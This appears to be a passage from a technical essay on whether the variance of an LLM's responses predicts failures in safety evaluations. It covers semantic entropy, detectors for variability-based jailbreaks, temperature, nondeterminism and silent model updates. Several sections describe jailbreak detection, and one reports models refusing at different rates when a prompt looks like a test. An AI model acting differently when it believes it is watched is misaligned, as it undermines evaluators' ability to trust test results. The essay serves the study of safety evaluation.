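| Answers per question | Counts only | Farquhar and colleagues' main version | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.792 |
| 9 | 0.793 | 0.794 | 0.800 |

The other combinations of three models and four question sets followed a similar pattern. Across all 12, the Bayesian method averaged 0.749 with two answers, compared with 0.677 for counts only. With five answers, the averages were closer, at 0.781 and 0.765. Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs only 59% as many samples as the original to detect wrong answers equally well.

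Simpler methods sometimes scored higher than the Bayesian method when Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, gave two answers per question. On a set of real search queries, P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true, scored 0.731 and the Bayesian method scored 0.705. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the probability of a single low-temperature answer scored 0.698 and the Bayesian method scored 0.667. With five answers, the Bayesian method scored higher than both. Mistral Small was the largest of the three models, and Farquhar and colleagues also found that P(True) improved with model size. P(True) might therefore compare better with the Bayesian method on the much stronger models of late 2026 than these averages suggest.

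### Where the improvement comes from

Very little of the improvement can come from pooling. Two answers either agree or disagree, so any score based on counts alone can take only two values. Pooling changes those values but not their order, just as it leaves the ranking of prompts by variance unchanged. A Bayesian score without the probabilities would therefore also get 0.699 on TriviaQA, so the rise to 0.768 must come from the probabilities. For a score with two values, an AUROC of 0.699 means that disagreement was about 40 percentage points more common on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right.

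With only one answer per prompt, methods based on agreement score exactly 0.5 because they have nothing to compare. The Bayesian method averaged 0.703 with one answer over the 12 combinations, more than the 0.677 that counting achieved with two. Farquhar and colleagues' main version also uses probabilities but gains little from them because it rescales them. If two answers agree, their entropy is zero whether the model gave them a probability of 0.9 or 0.0009.

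This reduces what an evaluator could gain by applying the method to safety tests. A provider may not reveal the probabilities, and even when it does, they are of little use for long responses. If a model wrote a 100-token response and gave each token a probability of 0.9, the exact text would have a probability of about 0.00003, so the limit would rule out almost nothing. An evaluator would need another way to use the probabilities, such as looking only at the first few tokens, where a refusal often begins.

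### Meanings that never appeared

Entropy estimated from a few answers also tends to be too low, because the answers miss some of the meanings the model could produce. If a model is equally likely to give either of two meanings, the true entropy is 0.69. Two answers agree half the time, so the estimate from two answers averages 0.35. With five answers, it averages 0.58. An estimate from five answers can't exceed 1.61, however many meanings the model can produce.

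McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this with five models and four question sets, comparing estimates from ten or fewer answers with a reference value from 100. They corrected for it with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $k$ different meanings appear among $n$ answers, and $f_1$ of them appear only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

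$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}.$$

Suppose three of five answers agree and the other two are each unique. The formula estimates $3 \times 5/(5-2) = 5$ meanings in total, two of them still unseen. It fails when every answer is unique, because the denominator is zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combined it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another.

With ten answers, the correction reduced the average squared error for every model on every question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about Wikipedia passages, the error fell from 0.78 to 0.50. On biomedical questions, which have more possible answers, the error for Mistral 7B fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The reference value is also an estimate, but it is based on 100 answers, which leave out far fewer meanings than ten do.

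The corrected entropy also predicted wrong answers better than the other entropy estimates. But two estimates of the number of meanings did better than the corrected entropy, and about as well as the best of the more complicated methods. The number of different meanings in a model's answers may therefore matter more for predicting errors than exactly how often each one occurs.

### When the evaluator has an answer key

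Semantic entropy is useful because it requires no answer key. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question can't check the answer, but can ask again and see whether it changes. The experiments therefore compared entropy with other methods that make predictions without using the right answer to the question. They did not test whether entropy improves predictions based on the share of sampled answers that were correct.

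In a safety evaluation, by contrast, a judge labels every response, which gives the failure rate directly, so variability is useful only if it improves on that rate. In the sotorasib example, three right answers and two copies of a wrong one have an entropy of 0.67, and so do two right answers and three copies of the wrong one. As with Miller's true-or-false questions, the share of correct answers would help predict in which of these two cases the model answers correctly at a lower temperature, but the entropy wouldn't.

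Entropy still predicts errors well in these experiments, presumably because a model gives the same answer repeatedly when it has learned a fact and different answers when it hasn't. Agreement between answers is therefore usually a sign that they are correct. There is no similar reason to expect agreement to indicate safety when a request is harmful, because a model can comply as consistently as it refuses.

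Answers can also differ in meaning without being wrong, as McCabe and colleagues warn. They built a small set of questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. A model might refuse a harmful request by citing the law in one response and suggesting a helpline in the next. Semantic entropy would count these as different meanings, although both are safe. An evaluator could instead group the responses by whether they refuse or comply, but the entropy of two groups depends only on the failure rate, as the variance does.

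### Variation as a sign of an attack

Several papers have tried to use variability to detect *jailbreaks*, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The results are less encouraging than those for factual questions.

*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's responses with the expected safe behaviour and flags unusual ones. The paper reports that the method works well, but this doesn't show that variability itself is informative, because the method measures distance from a refusal, which is closer to a mean harm score than to a measure of variability.

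Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, tested a simplified detector that looks for inconsistency among several responses to the same prompt. It caught more harmful cases than a detector based on word choice but raised many false alarms. This problem was worse for models with stronger safety training, because harmful responses were rare and harmless ones still varied. The study used small models and simple automatic judges, and one model produced only four successful jailbreaks in the main comparison, so the exact figures are unreliable.

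The false alarms arise partly because harmful responses are rare. Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.79, like semantic entropy, and its scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad responses. If 40% of a model's answers to trivia questions are wrong, about 84% of the highest-scoring tenth will be wrong. If only 2% of responses in a safety test are harmful, about 9% of the highest-scoring tenth will be harmful. An evaluator who checked that tenth first would find harmful responses at more than four times the base rate, but more than nine in ten of the responses checked would be harmless.

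Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, instead measured how improbable the important tokens among the first ten of a single response were under the model. These tokens were less predictable after jailbreaks than after harmless requests or plainly worded harmful ones, and the difference was large enough to detect many attacks. It makes sense that they were predictable after plainly worded harmful requests, since a well-trained model refuses those in much the same words each time.

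But jailbreaks also tend to contain strange text, and according to the paper, unfamiliar input should make a model less certain, so the measure could partly be detecting odd wording. It also identifies a type of prompt, but an evaluator would want to know which ordinary-looking prompts will fail under new conditions.

### Predicting a failure with itself

Luo and Gowda count a prompt as a successful jailbreak if any of its sampled responses is harmful, and they do not mention sampling separate responses for the inconsistency detector. If the same responses are used for both, a single harmful response among several refusals makes the prompt count as both unsafe and inconsistent. The detector is then partly predicting a result from the same responses that determined it.

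This overlap can make variability look like an almost perfect predictor even when there is no difference between prompts to predict. Suppose every prompt in a test has the same 10% failure rate. An evaluator takes three responses to each and calls a prompt unsafe if at least one fails, which happens to 27% of prompts. Nearly all of those prompts have a mix of passes and failures, because three failures in a row are very rare, and none of the other prompts do. Using mixed results to predict unsafe prompts would therefore give an AUROC of 0.998. If the evaluator took three new responses to each prompt to decide which were unsafe, the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

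Luo and Gowda's detector compares the content of responses, not their labels, so the overlap would be weaker in their study. The overlap could have helped the detector catch harmful cases without preventing false alarms, which matches their results. Farquhar and colleagues avoided the problem by checking a separate answer.

Even with separate samples, the analysis has to control for the mean harm score. Five samples give only a noisy estimate of that mean, so after this control, some of variability's apparent predictive power may come from information about the mean that the estimate missed.

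Suppose that failures under new conditions depend only on a prompt's true mean and correlate with it at 0.6, and that estimated variability correlates with the true mean at 0.5. Variability would then correlate with failures at 0.30, although it has no effect of its own. If five samples measure the mean with a reliability of 0.83 and the measurement errors are independent, adding the measured mean to the regression cuts the standardised coefficient for variability to 0.06, when it should be zero. A test with about 1,700 prompts would have an 80% chance of finding this false effect statistically significant. The joint model that Wiley and colleagues built for sleep data reduces the problem by estimating the true mean instead of treating the measured mean as exact.

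### Failures that never vary

No measure of variability can find a prompt that fails the same way every time, because five identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the training data contained a common misconception.

Safety training could make it harder to detect jailbreaks by measuring how much a model's responses vary. *The Consistency Confound*, a 2025 paper by Dhruv Trehan, argues in its subtitle that stronger alignment can break this kind of detection. The proposed explanation is that a model trained to respond consistently may also give nearly identical responses to a jailbreak, which leaves little variation to detect. The idea came from an automated research experiment described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026). AI systems in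 that experiment first tried semantic entropy as a sign of jailbreaks, then examined the cases it missed.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was unsafe every time on many BARC-Bench office tasks and safe every time on a few. Variance alone would not distinguish these two groups, but the mean does.

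## What happens to the variance when sampling settings or models change

The sleep model of Wiley and colleagues gives each adolescent one standard deviation for the whole vacation. An evaluator who borrows the model gives each prompt one standard deviation too, but usually wants conclusions about more than one sampling setting. If $\sigma_{is}^2$ is the within-prompt variance of prompt $i$ at setting $s$, the *stable-variance assumption* is that

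$$\sigma_{is}^2 = \sigma_i^2 \quad \text{for every setting } s \text{ to which the conclusion applies.}$$

Some uses of variance don't need this assumption. An evaluator can use variance measured at temperature 0.5 to predict failures at temperature 1 without knowing the variance at temperature 1. The assumption matters when the evaluator pools samples from several settings to estimate one variance, or learns a regression slope from variances at one setting and applies it to variances at another.

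### Three ways the assumption can mislead

Suppose a judge scores two prompts from 0 to 10, first at a low temperature and then at a high one. The table shows three possible results.

| Result | Prompt A's standard deviation | Prompt B's standard deviation | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances rise together | 1, then 2 | 2, then 4 | Unchanged |
| Prompts change rank | 1, then 3 | 2, then 2.5 | Unchanged |
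| A mean shifts | 1, then 1 | 2, then 2 | A's rises from 2 to 6 |

If the higher temperature multiplies every prompt's variance by four, B is still the more variable prompt, and the correlation between variance and any outcome stays the same. But a slope fitted at the low temperature would predict effects four times too large at the high one.

A change of rank does more damage, because an evaluator who sampled only at the low temperature would pick out the wrong prompt.

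When only A's mean shifts, neither prompt's variance changes. But an evaluator who pooled equal numbers of samples from the two temperatures would get a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.2$ for A, more than B's 2. A would look more variable than B even though it is less variable at both temperatures.

Larsen found that the average flip rate more than doubled between temperatures 0 and 1, so variances tend to rise with temperature, but the average doesn't show whether the prompts stayed in the same order when ranked by variance.

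### Splitting a pooled variance

With refuse-or-comply labels, the evaluator can calculate exactly how much of a pooled variance comes from changing the setting. Suppose a prompt fails with probability 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at four temperatures, and the evaluator takes the same number of samples at each. The overall failure rate is 0.25, so the pooled variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. The variances at the four temperatures are 0, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.24, which average 0.135. The remainder is the variance of the four failure rates around 0.25:

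$$\underbrace{0.1875}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{0.135}_{\text{within settings}} + \underbrace{0.0525}_{\text{between settings}}.$$

Changing the temperature accounts for 28% of the pooled variance. A prompt that fails 25% of the time at every temperature has the same pooled variance, but all of it comes from differences between samples at the same temperature.

Small samples distort the split because, with five samples at each temperature, the four observed failure rates differ partly by chance. If the evaluator puts those rates into the formula, the variance is on average 0.108 within temperatures and 0.073 between them, which exaggerates the effect of temperature. Dividing each temperature's sum of squares by four instead of five corrects the first figure, and subtracting the expected sampling noise in the rates corrects the second.

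### Why temperature affects some prompts more than others

Temperature divides the model's raw token scores, and a simple case shows what this does to the variance. Suppose the first token settles whether the model refuses, there is one refusing token and one complying token, and the refusing token's raw score is higher by a gap $g$. At temperature $T$, the failure probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{g/T}}.$$

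A prompt with a smaller gap has a larger variance at every temperature, so the ranking of prompts by variance stays the same when the temperature changes, but the ratios between their variances change. For gaps of 1 and 3, the variances at temperature 1 are 0.197 and 0.045, a ratio of about 4. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.105 and 0.0025, a ratio of about 43.

Changing the temperature can change which prompts have the largest variance if the model has many ways to begin complying. Suppose prompt C has one complying token, 2 points below the refusing token, and prompt D has 100 of them, each 6 points below. At temperature 0.5, the model complies with C 1.8% of the time and with D 0.06% of the time. At temperature 1, it complies with C 12% of the time and with D 20% of the time, so D has the larger variance. Each of D's complying tokens is very unlikely, but their combined probability grows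 quickly as the temperature rises. Real responses involve sampling hundreds of tokens, so this effect has many more chances to occur.

### Letting each prompt's variance change

To drop the stable-variance assumption, the evaluator can give each prompt its own starting variance and its own response to the setting. With temperature $T_s$ as the setting, the model for score $j$ of prompt $i$ is

$$x_{ijs} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(\mu_{is}, \sigma_{is}),$$
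$$\mu_{is} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_s + a_i + b_i T_s,$$
$$\log \sigma_{is}^2 = \eta_0 + \eta_1 T_s + u_i + v_i T_s.$$

The value $\eta_1$ describes how far all the variances rise together. The prompt's own intercept $u_i$ makes it more or less variable than others throughout, and its own slope $v_i$ lets it change rank. Since the mean has a separate intercept and slope, a shift in the mean no longer counts as variance. The stable-variance assumption is the special case in which $\eta_1$ and every $v_i$ are zero. (The model can't cover a setting with no randomness at all, because zero has no logarithm. For refuse-or-comply labels, the evaluator would model the failure probability instead, and the variance would follow from it.)

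*Beneath the Surface* (Williams, Mulder and colleagues, 2021) fitted a model of this form to the reaction times of 121 people, with about 48 trials per person in each condition. In one task, people counted the digits on a screen, which either matched the count, such as 333, or conflicted with it, such as 44. Conflicting digits slowed everyone down, by 65 milliseconds on average, and raised the standard deviation of reaction times by an average of 17%. Individual changes in standard deviation ranged from a fall of 28% to a rise of 115%, and about a quarter of the participants became both slower and more consistent.

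In the other task, people judged whether a letter was a vowel or a consonant while the letters around it agreed or conflicted. Conflict slowed people by only 2 milliseconds on average, and its average effect on variability was also indistinguishable from zero. Even so, 21% of participants became clearly more variable, which an analysis of averages would have missed.

People whom the conflict slowed more also tended to show a larger increase in variability, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.84 in the two tasks. Slower reaction times usually have a wider spread, so much of the change in variability may follow from the change in the mean. Harm scores are likely to behave similarly, because a prompt's scores have more room to vary when their mean moves away from zero.

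### What the extra slope costs

A change in a prompt's variance is harder to measure than the variance at either setting, because it is estimated from the difference between two noisy estimates. With $n$ normally distributed scores at each of two settings, the sampling variance of the change in $\log s^2$ is $2\psi'\!\left(\frac{n-1}{2}\right)$, which is 1.29 for five samples per setting. A prompt whose variance didn't change would typically appear to have changed by a factor of about three.

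Suppose the true change in log variance has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, roughly what the range of estimates in the counting task implies. The measured changes then have a reliability of 0.16 with five samples per setting and 0.53 with 20. A reliability of 0.8 requires about 66 samples per setting, or 132 per prompt.

A large test set can still show that prompts respond differently, even if it can't show which ones do. With 876 prompts and five samples at each of two settings, true differences of this size would add about three standard errors to the observed spread of changes.

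The choice of temperatures also matters. If log variance is linear in temperature, ten samples at each end of the range give an estimate of a prompt's slope with less than half the sampling variance of five samples at each of four temperatures spaced like Larsen's. But sampling at only two temperatures can't reveal a curve, and the two-token example above suggests there would be one.

### Variation at temperature zero

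In principle, a temperature of zero gives every prompt a variance of zero. Thinking Machines tested this by asking a large open model, Qwen 3 235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

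The cause is the rounding described earlier, which depends on the server's batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the rounding differences spread through the model's layers. They can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly equal, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).

Variance at temperature 0 mainly reflects whether the most likely tokens are nearly tied, so it measures something narrower than variance at temperature 1. If one prompt's refusing and complying tokens have probabilities of almost exactly 50% each, and another's have 60% and 40%, the two prompts have nearly the same variance at temperature 1. At temperature 0, only the first prompt's output is likely to vary.

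It is less clear how often batching changes refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested this by holding the prompts, weights and decoding rule fixed while changing the batches. Early results suggested an effect, but after further checks the paper supports only a limited claim about particular models.

Evaluators who run open models themselves can remove this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations to give the same result for any batch size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time to process a set of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version that is about 34% slower on average. It also lets users set a seed for each request to reproduce random samples at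 higher temperatures. The hardware still has to stay the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of chips and the precision of the arithmetic can change a model's answers and accuracy even when it always picks the most probable token.

With a hosted model, an evaluator can't control how requests are batched. Five samples taken within a minute may run under similar server loads and so understate the variation that users see over a day. Spreading the samples over several weeks would capture more of that variation but increase the risk that the provider changes the model partway through.

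### Changes behind an unchanged name

Such changes are common enough to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on hourly requests for a single token's probabilities from 189 hosted endpoints, run by 10 providers, over more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When asked about the changes, one provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details. A shift in one token's probability need not alter refusals, so these figures don't show how often safety behaviour changed.

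*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. They found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measured how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Any study of drift needs this kind of baseline, because ordinary sampling variation could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

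*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that results from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o changed between May and June 2026, although using a dated version should be safer. In May, eight runs gave an average score of 1.18 for how strongly the model, acting as an evaluator, was coupled to an adapting agent's preferences. In June, the same protocol gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software, such as a failure to read the model's replies, could also produce eight zeros, so this case is weak evidence about updates.

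Providers differ in what they promise about keeping a named model unchanged. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. The study still compared results from June and August, and treats the date as part of what it measured. Żatuchin's *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) warns that providers in general can change batching, numerical precision, safety filters or routing without changing the version.

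*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that most methods for checking hosted models try to detect whether a provider has swapped one model for another. They work well because they average out the variation within each model, but an evaluator who uses variance as a predictor wants to keep that variation.

A model update during data collection has the same effect as a temperature change. If a prompt fails 10% of the time before the update and 50% afterwards, and half its samples come from each period, the pooled variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the update. The evaluator can limit the harm by sampling every prompt once, then every prompt a second time, and so on. An update will then fall at nearly the same point for every prompt, and comparing the rounds may reveal it. If the evaluator instead finished one prompt before starting the next, the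 update would look like a difference between prompts.

### Which settings users can still change

Evaluators can no longer vary the temperature of some leading models. According to the AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, users must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the interface as largely unchanged, and LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers, lists any temperature other than 1.0 as an error.

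Whether users can set the temperature of an OpenAI model seems to depend on whether they can switch off its reasoning, the text it generates before answering. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, but that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when reasoning is off. According to OpenAI, users can switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Luna and some other models, but not in others, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule reported for GPT-5.2 still holds, users can set the temperature of some of the smaller models but not of Astra.

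Nobody outside the company can measure how Fable 5.1's refusals change between temperatures 0 and 1. Users can't lower its temperature either, so the variance at the default temperature is the one that applies in use. Evaluators can still vary the system prompt, the wording, the conversation before the request and the amount of reasoning, and any of these could replace temperature in the repaired model.

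Fable 5.1 also comes with separate safety classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's guide, the reply is then labeled as a refusal, and a developer can have another model answer instead. Five samples of one prompt could therefore include answers from two models and refusals from a classifier. Evaluators should record which system produced each response, because a change to the classifier could alter the variance even if the model stays the same.

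### How runs compare with prompts, models and time

Several recent studies divide the total variation in scores among its sources. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) sampled each of 12 models 100 times on each of ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle. The table shows the share of variance from each source.

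| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Version of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated samples | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

The share of the variance due to repeated samples is more than three times as large for one score as for the other, although both scores come from the same responses. A model's level of randomness therefore depends on what one measures about its answers.

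The analysis also assumes that repeated samples have the same variance for every model and prompt. Haase and colleagues cast doubt on this themselves when they report that asking a capable model to play a creative person drew highly varied responses, while strict formatting rules reduced diversity. If the scores are roughly normal, their 100 samples per combination of model and prompt are enough to estimate each variance with a standard error of about 14% and test the assumption directly.

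Prompt wording has a large effect on right-or-wrong answers too. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces and paraphrases to standard test questions. For some models, up to half of the variance in correctness lay between versions of the same question. They used the formula from the temperature example, with wordings in place of temperatures. But they ran each version only once, so their figure for wording includes ordinary sampling noise and is an upper limit.

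*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses artificial ratings of 120 short texts to illustrate how variation across prompts and models affects study planning. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as acceptable alternatives. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while one run of each of two prompts on each of two models raised it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances in advance, so these numbers illustrate the calculation and aren't evidence about real models.

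Żatuchin found that reliability depends heavily on which prompts a study compares. Five runs measured the average number of brands in an answer with a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 across five versions of one question, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. (These are corrected figures, because some results in the paper's first version came from synthetic data. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method.)

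Time is the least studied source of variance. Żatuchin's framework has a component for changes over time and between versions, but Haase and colleagues collected all their data in one month, and Kishore's simulation leaves time out. Each of these studies estimates a single residual variance for a whole data set or model. That estimate measures the average sampling noise, but not whether a prompt with highly variable outputs stays that way.

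### Changes with wording, conversation and signs of a test

Psychologists who give personality questionnaires to language models have had the same problem. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores fluctuated more than people's when they repeated a questionnaire, and that rewording the questions changed the answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) reviews many such results, including one in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. Lin notes that a low temperature gives the most repeatable scores but may be the least representative of ordinary use.

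Scores can be steady across separate conversations and still drift within one. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. For five of the six models, the standard deviation across 50 separate runs averaged 2% to 4% of the mean, and 30% of the combinations of question and condition produced the same score every time. But when the researchers added nine neutral exchanges to the conversation, symptom scores rose for four out of five models.

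*Stable Personas* (2026) reports drift in the opposite direction. Observers' ratings of strongly marked personas fell during conversations, while ratings of mild ones barely changed, probably because they started near zero. In both studies, pooling samples from different points in a conversation would have made a change in the mean look like variability.

A model may also behave differently if a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, presented 20 tasks as part of a safety evaluation, as messages from a live user, or with neither description. They used two wordings of each task and sampled each version of each wording seven times, for 840 responses per model. OLMo 3 Instruct refused 59.3% of the time in the evaluation version, 55.0% in the live version and 47.5% in the neutral one. Three other models refused less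 often in the evaluation version than in the live one, by 9 to 20 percentage points.

These results are preliminary because they come from only 20 tasks. The contrast between models mostly disappeared when a different judge labelled the responses, although OLMo was still more cautious in the evaluation version. A single task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful responses, so the averages don't describe a typical task well.

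If the effect is real, it limits what an evaluator can learn from variance, because safety evaluations only sample the model during tests. Suppose a model fails on a prompt 2% of the time when the prompt looks like a test and 20% of the time in ordinary use. The variance is 0.02 in the first case and 0.16 in the second, and taking more samples of the test version would only make the estimate of the 0.02 more precise.

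### Whether any variability is independent of the setting

Strictly speaking, no prompt has a single variance that holds at every setting. On deterministic software, every variance is zero at temperature zero, and most are above zero at temperature 1. A variance summarises the probabilities that a particular model assigns to responses under particular conditions, so it arguably means nothing without them. Lin makes a similar case about personality scores, which can reflect whatever features of the wording happen to produce consistent answers.

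Even if a prompt's variance changes with the settings, some prompts may be more variable than others at most settings. In the two-token example, the gap $g$ depends on the model's weights and the text, and temperature only changes how much variation the gap produces. Semantic entropy measured at temperature 1.0 predicted wrong answers at 0.1, and people's emotional variability correlated at 0.60 between rounds of ratings months apart, so it is plausible that a prompt's tendency to vary persists across settings. Neither finding shows that this is true of harm scores. In the two-token example, the gap is stable across temperatures, but it also determines the failure rate, so the evaluator could estimate it from the mean alone.

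In the repaired model, $r$ is the correlation between prompts' true log variances at two settings. A value near 1 means that prompts keep their relative variability, and a value near 0 means that each setting needs its own estimates. With few samples per prompt, noise makes the observed correlation much smaller than $r$. In the earlier pooling example with $d_0 = 6$, the logarithm of a five-sample variance has a reliability of 0.38, so the observed correlation would be 0.38 if $r$ were 1, and 0.19 if $r$ were 0.5.

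With 876 prompts, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.03, which could be small enough to distinguish these cases if the scores were close to normal. But the correlation could also be high because some prompts have mean scores near the middle of the scale at both settings, where scores have room to vary, while others always score zero. The evaluator would have to remove the part of the correlation that the means explain before attributing the rest to a tendency to vary.
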